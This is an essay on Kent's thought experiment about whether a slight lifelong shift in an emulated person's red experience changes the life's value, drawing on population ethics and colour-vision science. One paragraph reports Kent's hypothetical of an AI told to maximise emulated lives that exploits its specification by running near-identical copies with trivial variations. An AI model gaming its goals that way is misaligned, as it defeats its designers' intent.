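# Whether a small lifelong change in experience alters the value of an emulated life

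## Kent's thought experiment and the claim about red

The case of the shifted red is a thought experiment in value theory. It compares two emulations of the same person, each produced by software that reproduces the working of the person's brain. In one, everything looks as it would have looked to the original person. In the other, all red things look very slightly different throughout the emulated life. The two emulations are otherwise alike in everything the emulated person feels, thinks and remembers. The physicist Adrian Kent, of the University of Cambridge, described the case in 2017, in a text he revised in 2019, and concluded that the difference should matter little to the life's value.

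Kent's subject is population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Philosophers in this field mostly compare lives that differ in happiness, length or number. Kent keeps all of these fixed and changes only what one range of experiences is like for the person who has them (their phenomenal character). The change lasts a whole life but is otherwise about as small as a change in a life can be.

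### What an emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain it models, by whatever means. An emulation does so by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. Kent's question needs an emulation in this strict sense because it concerns how red looks to someone, and a program that only talked about red as Alice used to would give little reason to think that anything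 looked red to it. The thought experiment also assumes that the emulation is conscious, though nobody knows whether one would be.

Nobody was close to emulating a human brain in late 2026. The largest complete wiring diagram of a brain is of a male fruit fly's and contains 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest sample mapped down to single synapses, the junctions between neurons, at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Emulation also requires building a working model from the wiring diagram. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and fed, though its *How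 the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Two weeks later a University of Washington team got a virtual fly body to walk using the wiring of a worm, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so lifelike walking is weak evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's brain. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) states that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026) is an AI model that will learn from scans of about 100 people, which are too coarse to pick out single neurons. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to the 2025 report, thinks human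 brain emulation is probably a few decades away.

### Alice and the four options

Kent's thought experiment begins with Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. The disease has ruined her body but left her brain intact, and there is just enough time to scan it before she dies. Software can then continue her life from that age. Bob and others of the same age are in the same position. Kent stipulates that they are all equally admirable and would all have equally valuable lives as emulations, which rules out choosing between them on merit.

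Nothing passes between an emulation and the outside world, so nobody watches Alice's emulated life and it has no effect on anyone else. No run contains any memory or inkling of another run. This removes most of the ordinary reasons for wanting someone to go on living, since Alice's friends do not get her back and nobody benefits from anything she does. If the program is worth running, it is because her life is good in itself.

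The emulation is also deterministic. Two runs that start from the same scan go through exactly the same states in the same order. If those states fix what Alice experiences, she lives the same life in both runs. No two ordinary human lives match in this way, since even the lives of identical twins differ from the start.

Suppose there are enough resources for N lives. One could run Alice's life N times in parallel, on N computers, or N times in series, one after another on a single computer. One could instead run the lives of N different people, again in parallel or in series.

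Kent finds no reason to care whether the emulations run in parallel or in series. He assumes that every run will finish, which rules out the worry that a catastrophe might cut a long series short. People may also care more about their contemporaries than about distant descendants, because they share more memories and attitudes with them, but this gives no reason to prefer either arrangement, since Alice and Bob are both our contemporaries and their emulations start from the same memories whenever they are run.

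It is harder to choose between running one life many times and running many different lives once each. If each run has value V and values add up, N runs of Alice are worth NV, and so are single runs of N different people. Kent thinks it plausible that repeating Alice would use fewer resources, in which case adding up the values would favour filling all the computers with Alice.

Many people will feel that something has gone wrong here, and Kent distinguishes two forms of this feeling. Replication inferiority is the view that N runs of one life are worth less than N different lives. Replication futility is the view that running the same life again adds no value. Futility implies inferiority, at least if the different lives each have some value, but someone who thinks a second run of Alice is worth half as much as the first accepts only inferiority.

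Kent describes two ways of arriving at futility. One can accept that every run is a separate stream of experience and still think that, once the universe contains Alice's life, repeating it achieves nothing, even for Alice. Or one can deny that there are separate streams. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then perhaps the number of machines doing the same processing does not affect how many experiences there are. Counting machines is also harder than it looks. Kent points out that if one imagines every wire in a computer divided lengthwise, the computer could equally well be counted as several running in step. He also reads the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote about duplicated people in the 1980s, as leaning towards futility.

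The natural argument for inferiority alone is diminishing returns, but Kent is not convinced by it. The eleventh orange is worth less to us than the first because we have grown tired of oranges. Nobody outside the emulations meets an Alice, so nobody there can grow tired of her, and Alice cannot grow tired of a life she does not remember living. Another argument is that it seems unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. This has some force, but it has little to do with copying, since it would count just as much against giving Alice N completely different lives and Bob none. In the end Kent relies on an intuition. He finds it hard to believe that making a universe with a billion identical Alices is as good as making one with a billion different people.

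### From a brief glitch to a lifelong shift

Kent next supposes that the copies are not quite perfect, and that a fault causes a brief glitch once or twice in an emulated life. A brief glitch is a small, momentary change in experience that has no later effects, such as a slightly different shade in one pixel of the visual field or a very subtle change in an emotion.

Kent begins his argument about the glitch by claiming that if a pixel in your own visual field had once flickered in this way, your life would have had almost exactly the value it has now. He takes this to be an instance of a continuity principle, which holds that lives that differ little in experience differ little in value. He later states the principle as a formula.

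He then applies the same reasoning to groups of lives. N perfect runs of Alice should have almost the same total value as N runs that each contain a different glitch, even though no two of the glitched runs are identical. So if repeating a life exactly adds no value, repeating it almost exactly can add very little at most. And if exact repetitions are worth less than different lives, so are repetitions that are close enough to exact.

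Kent's argument rules out the view that a second identical run of Alice is worthless but any life not identical to hers counts in full. That seems right, because on this view a single flicker in the corner of Alice's eye would give an otherwise worthless repetition the full value of a new life.

Kent's conclusion about N lives needs more than the judgement about a single life. Some quantities can jump when the items in a group change only slightly, such as the number of different shades among pots of paint. Two pots of the same red count as one shade, but the slightest change to either makes two. Someone who thinks that the value of a group depends on how many different lives it contains could agree with Kent about each life taken singly and still reject his conclusion about N of them. Kent would presumably reply that value does not behave like a count of shades, which is plausible but is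 a further claim.

Kent then turns to the colour red. He now allows the change to last throughout an emulated life (the lifelong shift), so long as it is small enough. He writes that it "should not matter that much" if an emulation has slightly altered experiences of shades of red all his life, "so long as these have no other significant experiential consequences" (the isolation clause).

The clause is fairly loosely worded. It excludes only "significant" consequences, so it allows small knock-on effects, and Kent does not say how small they must be. It is also limited to "experiential" consequences, so it places no limit on software differences that do not affect what Alice experiences. It has to allow some differences in the software, since something in the program must differ for the reds to look different.

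Kent gives no separate argument for the lifelong shift. He presents it as pressing the earlier point "a little further", but it is a larger step than that suggests. If Alice's emulated life lasts sixty years, with sixteen waking hours a day, a one-second glitch affects one of about 1.3 billion waking seconds. Someone with no view about how much shades of colour matter might well think the glitch negligible just because it is so short. The lifelong shift affects every second in which Alice sees anything red. Because it isn't brief, the case for ignoring it has to rest entirely on the smallness of the difference in shade and the absence of side effects.

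The condition about consequences also means something different in the two cases. With the glitch, Kent rules out effects that come later. The lifelong shift lasts as long as Alice is alive, so he has to rule out effects that accompany it, such as effects on what she notices or which things she finds beautiful. A flicker in one pixel could easily have neither kind of effect, but it is less obvious that someone could experience a different red for sixty years without other effects on their life.

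### Worth, identity and added value

The altered run raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is worth as much as the unaltered run would have been. The second is whether the life in it is still Alice's. The third is how much value it adds when the unaltered run also exists.

The question of worth is how good the emulated life is in each of two situations. In one, the only run is Alice with her ordinary reds, and in the other, the only run is Alice with shifted reds. Neither situation involves copies, so a person can answer without holding any view about replication. This is the main question about the shifted red, and Kent answers it with the continuity principle for single lives.

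Whether the altered life is still Alice's is a question about personal identity. Some people doubt that any emulation would continue the life of the person scanned. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. As a group, they rated emulation the revival method most likely to be developed first, but they were divided on whether it could count as genuine revival. If it could not, neither run would be Alice, regardless of how red looks in each.

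In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, a later paper on the foundations of quantum theory, Kent (2023) imagines a scanner that produces a perfect physical copy of a man called Bob. Assuming that both are conscious and regard themselves as continuing Bob's life, Kent finds it natural to say that there was one person before the copying and there are two afterwards. Their locations already distinguish them, and he expects their later experiences soon to do so too. He expects this even if one has seen a 0 and the other a 1 in otherwise identical experiments, because the different memories would subtly influence their moods and behaviour. This is in slight tension with the isolation clause. If seeing one digit rather than another can affect someone's moods, a lifetime of different reds might do so too, although a subtle influence need not be a significant one.

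Whether an emulation is Alice does not settle how valuable its life is. Bob's emulated life is certainly not Alice's, but Kent stipulates that it is just as valuable. An emulation that spent sixty years in pain might be Alice beyond doubt and still have a far worse life than she would otherwise have had. So someone who thought that the shifted reds made a new person would still have to ask whether that person's life was any worse.

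Suppose the ordinary run is worth 100 on some scale, and the shifted run would be worth 99.9 if it were the only one. If values simply add up, the two runs together are worth 199.9. If futility holds, and holds approximately for near-identical runs as Kent argues, together they are worth only slightly more than 100. The shifted life is equally good to live in both cases, but it adds much less value to the world in the second. The figure of 99.9 therefore doesn't determine how much value the shifted run adds to a world that also contains the ordinary one.

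Added value is nevertheless why Kent discusses the shifted red. He is worried about a future artificial intelligence instructed to produce as many emulated lives as it can. It might find the human life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. If its designers foresaw this and specified that identical lives have no independent value, Kent expects that it would turn to small, easily made variations on a single life. A slightly different red for each copy of Alice would be an obvious one to try.

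## What a slightly shifted red is, and the people who already have one

Giving each copy of Alice a slightly different red would require changing something between the light that reaches her emulated eyes and the experience it produces. Colour vision has several stages, and the effects of a change depend on the stage at which it is made. People with normal sight already differ at several of these stages, so the lifelong shift is less unusual than it sounds.

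### From light to an experience of red

Visible light has wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A ripe tomato absorbs most of the shorter wavelengths and reflects the longer ones. The reflected light falls on the cones, the cells of the retina that serve daylight vision. Each cone contains one of three light-sensitive pigments. *The molecular basis of variation in human color vision* (Deeb, 2005) reports that these pigments absorb light best at about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. Vision scientists call the three types of cone S, M and L, for short, medium and long wavelengths. The L cones matter most for seeing red, although light of 560 nanometres looks yellowish green.

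A single cone carries no information about colour. Its response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a dim light near its peak and a bright light far from it can have exactly the same effect. Colour comes from comparing cones of different types. One comparison subtracts the signal of the M cones from that of the L cones. If the result is positive the light looks reddish, and if it is negative the light looks greenish. Another sets the S cones against the other two types and distinguishes blue from yellow. Vision scientists call the results opponent signals. In a simple model, the red–green signal at wavelength λ is

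R(λ) = g × L(λ) − M(λ)

where L(λ) and M(λ) are the sensitivities of the two cone types and g is the weight that the nervous system gives to the L cones. When R is zero, the light looks neither reddish nor greenish. The wavelength at which this happens is known as unique yellow, and people can find it very precisely by adjusting a light until every trace of red and green has gone. Neitz, Carroll and colleagues (2002), in *Color Perception Is Mediated by a Plastic Neural Mechanism*, calculate that unique yellow would lie near 545 nanometres if both cone types had equal weight. It actually averages 578, which implies that g is about 0.64. They think they know why. In daylight the M cones absorb only six or seven photons for every ten that the L cones absorb, so a weight of 0.6 to 0.7 makes the two signals cancel and average daylight looks neutral.

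The opponent signals then go to the cortex, which transforms them further. Emery and Webster (2019) note in *Individual differences in color vision* that much less is known about how people differ in the stages after the cones. Nobody knows which activity in the cortex makes a tomato look its particular red.

The designers of an emulation could shift Alice's reds at any of these stages. They could make the red things in her simulated surroundings slightly more orange, though this would change her world and not her colour vision. They could move the sensitivity curve of her L pigment by a few nanometres, or alter the ratio of L cones to M cones. They could also change g, or something later in the cortex.

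These changes would have different effects. A different pigment alters which colours match, so two red fabrics that looked identical to the ordinary Alice might look different to the altered one. A different g moves the boundary between reddish and greenish but leaves every match unchanged, because two lights that have the same effect on each type of cone still do. A change late in the cortex might leave both the matches and the boundary alone and affect only what red is like. That would come closest to Kent's description, and it would happen at the stage scientists understand least.

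A shift could also happen by accident. If the scan covered Alice's brain but not her eyes, the designers would have to supply a standard pair, which could not match everyone's original eyes.

### How slight a slight shift is

Kent does not say how large a slight shift can be. Vision science has a unit for this, the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. When a test has two possible answers, researchers often count detection as reliable if 75% of the answers are correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

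The Cambridge Colour Test is one way to measure how well a person can tell colours apart. The screen shows a field of coloured spots, some of which form a letter C in a slightly different colour, and the person says which of four sides the gap is on. The test reduces the difference in colour until the person can only just find the gap. After repeating this in 16 directions away from white, researchers can draw a small ellipse of colours that this person cannot tell from white.

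Alice never sees her two possible reds side by side, so we can't apply the unit to her directly. Suppose a tomato looks to the shifted Alice exactly as a slightly more orange tomato would look to the ordinary Alice. The size of the shift is then the number of just-noticeable differences between the two tomatoes, as the ordinary Alice would judge them. If it is less than one, she could not tell the tomatoes apart even on the same plate, and we may doubt that the two Alices' experiences differ at all. If it is very large, tomatoes look orange or brown to the shifted Alice. Kent's claim is most interesting for a shift of between one and perhaps five, which is large enough to make a real difference in experience but small enough that the ordinary Alice would need to compare the tomatoes directly to see it.

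### People who differ from birth

The best-understood difference between people with normal colour vision comes from a single letter of DNA on the X chromosome, which determines whether the L pigment has the amino acid serine or alanine at position 180. *Worlds of difference* (Mollon, 1992) describes two experiments on this variant. Merbs and Nathans produced both versions of the pigment in cultured cells and found that the alanine version absorbed light best at 552.4 nanometres and the serine version at 556.7. Winderickx and colleagues then studied 50 men with normal colour vision, of whom 62% had serine and 38% alanine.

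According to Deeb, a member of the second team, each man looked at a yellow light (590 nanometres) next to a mixture of red light (644 nanometres) and green light (541 nanometres), and said when the two looked the same. Men with serine generally needed less red in the mixture, as one would expect if their L cones responded more strongly to long wavelengths. The two groups' results overlapped, so the variant cannot be the only cause of differences in matching.

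Later measurements suggest a slightly smaller effect. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, a 2023 paper, gives an average difference of 2.7 nanometres between the two versions, based on people who have only one of the relevant pigment genes. The proportions also vary around the world. Deeb puts the frequency of alanine at 20% among African Americans and 16% among Japanese people. According to *The association between L:M cone ratio, cone opsin genes and myopia susceptibility*, 45% of Norwegian men with normal colour vision have serine, compared with 80% of East Asians. If this difference in the pigment affects how red looks, the most common experience of red differs slightly between Norway and Japan.

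Women have two X chromosomes, so they can carry both versions. Those who do have one version in some of their L cones and the other in the rest. These women's colour matches tend to fall between those of the two groups of men. Mollon wondered whether some of them might see an extra dimension of colour that no man can see.

These differences can be large enough to notice. *Variability of Rayleigh and Moreland test results using anomaloscope in young adults* (2021) found that healthy young people's red–green matches ranged from about 36 to 53 units on the instrument's scale, with a mean of 44. A mixture that looks right to someone at one end of this range can look too red or too green to someone at the other, so for that pair of lights, at least, the two people differ by more than one just-noticeable difference.

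People also disagree about which lights look like the unique hues, the purest examples of red, yellow, green and blue. Speaks (2009) notes in *Intentionalism, spectrum shifts, and the puzzle of true blue* that, among people with normal vision, the range of lights picked as unique green overlaps with the range picked as unique blue. One person may therefore see pure green where another sees pure blue, a much larger difference than a slight shift.

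Unique yellow behaves differently. Neitz and colleagues measured it in 32 people with normal colour vision and estimated their ratios of L to M cones from the electrical response of their retinas to flickering light. The ratios ran from about 10:1 to 0.4:1, a 25-fold range. The researchers found no relation between cone ratio and unique yellow, although someone with ten times as many L cones as M cones might be expected to see redness in lights that other people call yellow. They concluded that each brain adjusts g to suit its own retina. If so, people can differ greatly at an early stage of colour vision without a corresponding difference in what they see.

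### When one person's colours change

Neitz and colleagues then tested whether g can still change in adults. Three men and one woman wore red or green contact lenses or goggles, or spent time in a room with filtered lights, for 4 to 12 hours a day over 10 to 24 days. The researchers measured unique yellow each day before the filtering began, when ordinary after-images from the previous day had long since faded.

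Unique yellow moved a little further from its starting point with each day of filtering. After red filters the unfiltered world looked greener, and after green filters it looked redder. Some wavelengths the volunteers had called red came to look green to them. *Long-term renormalization of chromatic mechanisms following cataract surgery* (Delahunt, Webster and colleagues, 2004) gives the total shift, in a later summary, as about 4 nanometres in either direction. Since people can distinguish yellow lights only one or two nanometres apart, this is a few just-noticeable differences, about the size of the shift in Kent's case. The volunteers' shift disappeared within one to two weeks of the last filtering session.

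A lifetime of unusual input can change g much more. Neitz and colleagues also studied five men with deuteranomaly, the most common inherited weakness of red–green vision. In deuteranomaly, a pigment very like the L pigment replaces the normal M pigment. One of these men had a unique yellow of 603 nanometres, which implies a weight of 0.92. With the usual weight of 0.64, his unique yellow would have been beyond 700 nanometres, outside the visible range, and he would have had almost no useful red–green vision.

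The lens of the eye yellows with age and blocks more and more short-wavelength light, yet few people report any significant change in how colours look, according to *A Long-term Chromatic Adaptation Mechanism*, a web page from a vision laboratory. Many do notice a change when a surgeon replaces the yellowed lens with a clear one. Delahunt and colleagues mention a patient who, after the operation, saw a richer violet-blue in the morning sky and a violet tinge in whites.

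Their own study followed four cataract patients aged 63 to 84, before surgery and for six months to a year afterwards. The patients adjusted the colour of a disc on a screen until it looked colourless. Just after surgery they generally chose a yellowish disc, because a neutral one now looked blue. Over about three months their choices drifted back towards their pre-surgery settings, then settled just short of them. The patients' ability to tell colours apart had generally returned to normal within a day, so for weeks they could distinguish colours normally even though the colours did not look as they used to.

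People rarely notice the lenses of their eyes yellowing, mostly because the brain compensates along the way and leaves little shift to notice. The compensation is incomplete in people with dense cataracts. Before their operations, the patients tended to choose a slightly bluish disc as colourless, which suggests that the world looked slightly yellow to them. That leftover tint may be the nearest thing in the medical literature to Kent's lifelong shift, since it is small and can last for years without attracting much attention. Even to healthy people, colours may not always look exactly the same. *Adjusting to a sudden "aging" of the lens* cites evidence that colour vision adapts as the seasons change the colours of the landscape.

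Rotating all the hues at once is a far more drastic change. In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015) used a camera, a laptop and sealed goggles to make red things look blue, green things red and blue things green. Two of the researchers were the subjects. One wore the equipment for several hours at a time over a week, and the other wore it continuously for six days.

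At first the colours of objects were unstable. One of the men spent several minutes switching his office light on and off, amazed that everything in the room changed hue. Within a few days objects kept steady colours again, but they were still the wrong colours, and tomatoes looked blue to the end. The man who wore the goggles continuously panicked twice because everything seemed normal and he thought the equipment had failed. He had to look at his hand and see that it was purple to reassure himself that the goggles were still working.

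The rotation also changed how the men rated food and people. Dishes they had rated about one standard deviation above average fell to two below when the colours first changed, and recovered to 0.4 below by the end. Their ratings of the attractiveness of people in photographs fell much less. These results are only suggestive, because there were two subjects and both knew what the experiment was about. Mroczko-Wąsowicz, in *What Can Sensorimotor Enactivism Learn from Studies on Phenomenal Adaptation*, calls them "far from conclusive". Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, got a consistent result for hue. They had people go about everyday activities for four hours in headsets that rotated hues by 120 or 240 degrees, and found no shift in unique yellow or unique blue. The participants also disliked the colours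 of their food, and some of what they saw felt unreal. Four hours is too short to rule out slow adaptation to a rotation, since cataract patients need three months to adapt.

A lifelong shift is harder to produce than it first appears, because a faithful emulation of Alice's brain would recalibrate too. If the designers changed only her L pigment, or set g to a new value on the first day, much of the shift might vanish within weeks or months. To make it last, they would have to change the target of the recalibration, or a later stage that recalibration does not affect. The emulated life also begins at 21, with Alice's memories of ordinary reds, so the first weeks might resemble those after cataract surgery. She might notice a shift of several just-noticeable differences at first and later stop thinking about it.

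### Block's shifted spectra

In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra* (1999), the philosopher Ned Block argued that people of different gender, race or age probably have slightly shifted colour experiences. He thought this ordinary variation could establish some of the same philosophical conclusions as a much older and more extreme thought experiment, in which one person's red is another person's green.

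Block made the case at greater length in "Sexism, Racism, Ageism and the Nature of Consciousness", which Pautz and Stoljar quote extensively in *Introduction*, an overview of his work. He cites genetic variation in cone pigments, a pigment in the centre of the retina that varies with age and skin colour, and the yellowing of the lens. He also reports that women tend to find men's red–green matches too red or too green. *Sex and vision II* has since found significant differences between men and women in the hues they see in lights of a single wavelength. Block thinks nothing in the evidence justifies dismissing such findings by calling one group's colour vision normal and everyone else's defective. His paper's title refers to this way of dismissing them.

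He argues against intentionalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents the world. Speaks lays out the argument as follows. Suppose that a chip of paint looks pure blue to Jack and greenish blue to Jill. Both have normal vision, so neither is misperceiving the chip. Since the chip has only one colour, both experiences must represent it as having that colour. They also represent everything else about the chip in the same way. The two experiences therefore have the same representational content but differ in what they are like, so intentionalism is false.

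Intentionalists have attacked several of these steps. Some hold that the chip has different colours relative to different people. Michael Tye suggests that Jack and Jill both see its broad colour correctly but that at least one of them is wrong about the exact shade, since there was no selection pressure to see exact shades accurately. Jonathan Cohen and colleagues object that people with normal vision disagree about broad colours too, because some see as unique green what others see as unique blue. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert accept that if the chip is greenish blue, Jack is mistaken. Speaks finds it odd for Block to insist that Jack's and Jill's experiences represent the chip in the same way if Jill would say that it looks greenish and Jack would deny it.

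This dispute hardly matters for Kent's purposes, because all sides accept that Jack's and Jill's experiences differ. It affects only whether one red can be more correct than another. If Block is right, the shifted Alice is not mistaken about anything. If Tye or Byrne and Hilbert are right, one of the two Alices may be slightly mistaken about the shade of every tomato she sees, which makes her life worse only if accurate perception is good in itself.

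A sceptic could instead deny that the measurements reveal anything about what colours are like for different people. Matching tests show which lights look the same to someone, not how they look, and naming tests may only show how people use words.

This goes too far in the case of matching. Suppose two lights look exactly the same to Jack but one looks redder to Jill. If each light looked to Jill as it looks to Jack, the two would look the same to her as well. So at least one of the lights must look different to Jill than it does to Jack, provided it makes sense to compare experiences between people at all. But the test does not show which one, and the lights are unusual mixtures made in a laboratory. Deeb goes beyond the evidence in writing that men with serine "perceive a deeper red in a natural scene". Their L cones do absorb more long-wavelength light, but if the brain responds by giving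 those cones less weight, as the work of Neitz and colleagues suggests, a tomato may look much the same to men with and without serine.

The sceptic's objection is stronger when the evidence is how people name colours. If Jack calls a chip pure blue and Jill calls it greenish, they may have the same experience but draw the boundary of "greenish" in different places. Neitz and colleagues consider a related worry, that people agree about unique yellow only because they share a language. They reply that coloured filters changed the volunteers' choices within days, and that men with deuteranomaly choose different yellows from other people in the same culture, so the choices don't depend on vocabulary alone. The evidence that colour experience differs is strongest where the same person has lived with both sets of colours, as the cataract patients have. It is quite strong for greens and for laboratory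 lights, and weakest for the everyday reds that concern Kent, although it would be surprising if all the other colours varied between people and red did not.

### Why nobody ranks lives by their reds

If people's reds do differ, something like Kent's case is already common, and nobody treats it as a reason to value one life above another. Nobody thinks that lives in Norway are better or worse on average because fewer Norwegian men have serine at position 180. A biographer would not change her mind about how well her subject's life had gone on discovering which version he had. This supports Kent's view, and in one respect it supports more than he claims, because the natural differences come with all their side effects, while his isolation clause would exclude any significant ones.

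The habit may, however, reflect ignorance of the differences rather than a judgement about them. Nobody could have ranked lives by position 180 before 1986, when Nathans and colleagues first published the sequences of the pigment genes, and very few people today know which version they have. Lead paint harmed children even before anyone knew that it damages their brains, when nobody thought a childhood was worse for being spent in a house full of it.

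People who know about the differences are better witnesses. Mollon thought that the significance of the 1992 discoveries for psychologists "cannot be exaggerated", and he wrote that a difference of one nucleotide places people in "distinct phenomenal worlds". He did not suggest that life was better in either world, but that was not his subject. Cataract patients have seen colours both before and after a shift, but Delahunt and colleagues measured only what they saw. The operation also improves eyesight in other ways, so it would be hard to say how much the colours mattered. The volunteers who wore coloured lenses would be easier to learn from. For a week or two after they took the lenses off for the last time, they saw a slightly greener or redder world with otherwise ordinary eyesight, and someone could have asked them whether that made those days any worse.

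## Whether the shift can leave the rest of experience alone

Cataract surgery changes how red looks to people, but it also changes how well they see. In Kent's case, Alice's reds change and nothing else significant in her experience does. Whether anyone could live such a life depends partly on how colours affect the rest of the mind, and partly on what makes an experience of red the experience it is.

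### Side effects of a different red

Suppose everything red looks slightly more orange to Alice than it otherwise would. Red and orange things look more alike to her, and red and purple things less alike. Holly berries stand out a little less from their leaves, because orange is nearer to green than red is. Rare beef looks slightly more cooked, which might affect what she orders. A blushing face looks slightly less flushed, which might affect whether she notices that she has embarrassed someone. A painting that relies on the contrast between scarlet and orange is less striking to her.

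Memory causes a further difficulty. Alice may remember her grandmother's red coat from before the scan. If the shift affects only what she sees, a coat of the same red will look slightly different from the one she remembers, and she may notice. If it also affects what she pictures when she remembers, the coats will match, but her memories will have changed too.

The effects may extend beyond colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes Wittgenstein's example of someone who wakes to find red and blue exchanged and says that glowing coal looks cold and the sky warm. Red may look warm for reasons other than its association with fire. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues more generally that a colour experience's nature depends partly on its relations to things other than colours.

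Nobody has measured these effects for a slight shift. When Grush and colleagues rotated all the hues by about a third of a circle, their two subjects' ratings of favourite dishes fell by about three standard deviations. If Alice's shift were a fiftieth as large, and the effect shrank in proportion, her ratings would fall by 0.06 standard deviations, which she would hardly notice. But the effect may not shrink in proportion, since food might look fine up to a certain point and then suddenly look spoiled.

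Almost any real change to Alice's reds would therefore break a condition of "no other consequences". But Kent's clause excludes only "significant" ones, and a marginally less appetising steak is hardly significant. Some of the accompanying changes are arguably part of the shift itself rather than consequences of it, because looking more orange partly means looking more like orange things.

### Colours as positions on a map

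These likenesses matter because some philosophers and scientists think that they are all there is to a colour experience. Researchers can measure them. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes a typical task, in which a participant looks at a reference colour and says whether, for example, purple or orange looks more like it. After collecting many such answers, the researchers arrange the colours in space so that the more alike two colours look, the closer together they are. For people with normal vision, the result is a lopsided solid in which hue changes around the middle, lightness increases upwards, and saturation, or vividness, increases outwards.

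The psychologist Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, asks which changes to a person's colours would preserve this map. If the map is a simple circle of hues, any rotation preserves it. Every hue could look a few steps further round the circle and still be as similar to the others as before. But if the circle also marks the four unique hues, the smallest rotation that works is a quarter turn, which takes red to yellow or blue.

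Lightness rules out more changes, because the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Palmer finds only three candidates left. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the last makes all three swaps. Even these may be detectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between green and yellow, so a test could reveal a swap of red and green.

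All three changes are drastic. Palmer was not discussing slight shifts, but his analysis implies that even a slight shift among human colours would change the map. If all of Alice's hues moved a few steps towards orange, a different light would look pure red to her. If only her reds moved, they would end up closer to orange and further from purple. Suppose a red and an orange are 20 just-noticeable differences apart, and the red moves three steps towards the orange. Only 17 steps then remain between them, so Alice will confuse some fabrics that she could once tell apart.

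In 1999 Palmer published a more general conclusion, the isomorphism constraint. Under this constraint, behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences relate to one another but not which experiences they are. Two structures are isomorphic if their parts correspond one to one and stand in the same relations. If two people's colours have exactly the same map, nothing they say or do can show whether they see the same colours.

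Some of Palmer's critics deny that there is anything to discover about experiences beyond the relations among them. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that two different sets of experiences with all the same relations could not exist, because nobody can coherently specify them. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. It argues that the brain actively produces experience through processes that can be studied, and that there is no passive observer inside to witness a hidden difference.

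On the structural view, a colour experience has no character beyond its place on the map. For a tomato to look red is for it to look very like a poppy, somewhat like an orange, very unlike grass, and so on for every other colour. Alice's reds can therefore shift only if some of these similarities change, and that would break the isolation clause, because the character of her other colours consists partly in their similarity to red. The philosopher Keith Allen concludes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that anyone who sees red differently from you sees every other colour differently as well.

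One could reply that blue does not really change when red does. If Alice's brother grows an inch, she becomes an inch shorter relative to him, but her own height stays the same. That reply works for anyone who thinks blue has a character of its own, but not for a strict structuralist, who thinks blue has nothing corresponding to Alice's height.

Even so, the change in blue must be small. Write d(a, b) for the distance between two colours on the map, r for the old red, r′ for the new red and c for any other colour. In any space where a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

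|d(r′, c) − d(r, c)| ≤ d(r, r′)

If the reds move three steps, no other colour's distance from red can change by more than three steps. On the structural view, the strict condition that nothing else may change cannot be met, but the changes elsewhere on the map can be no larger than the shift in red. There are many of these changes, because every colour has a distance from red. But they are all aspects of a single change, and it would be odd to count that change again for each colour.

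### Matching two people's colours without labels

Most comparisons of colour maps assume that my experience of a red card corresponds to yours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared maps without that assumption. They recruited 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 colour-blind people online, and asked them to judge how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers built each map from the combined answers of a group of 128 people.

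They then removed the colour labels from two maps and had a computer search for the pairing of points that best preserved the distances within each map. This is a little like matching two unlabelled maps of Europe by the distances between cities. If the maps are similar enough and have no misleading symmetries, Paris on one should be paired with Paris on the other. The researchers restored the labels only after the matching, then counted how often a colour had been paired with itself.

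They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups. When both groups had normal colour vision, a colour's most likely partner was the same colour 51% of the time on average, against 1.1% by chance. The same colour was among the five most likely partners 94% of the time, against 5.4% by chance. The method worked about as well when both groups were colour-blind, with 57% exact matches. When one group had normal vision and the other was colour-blind, exact matches fell to 3.8%.

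The failure to match colour-blind maps with colour-typical ones is most relevant to the isolation clause. In one comparison, the distances in the two maps had a correlation of 0.66, so the maps were similar overall. The researchers think the matching failed because reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map. A difference in one part of the colour map can therefore disrupt the match across all of it, which fits Allen's argument. But red–green colour blindness is a far larger difference than Kent's, so the experiment does not show that a slight shift would have the same effect. In the researchers' simulations, maps with correlations of about 0.7 matched almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on where the differences lay.

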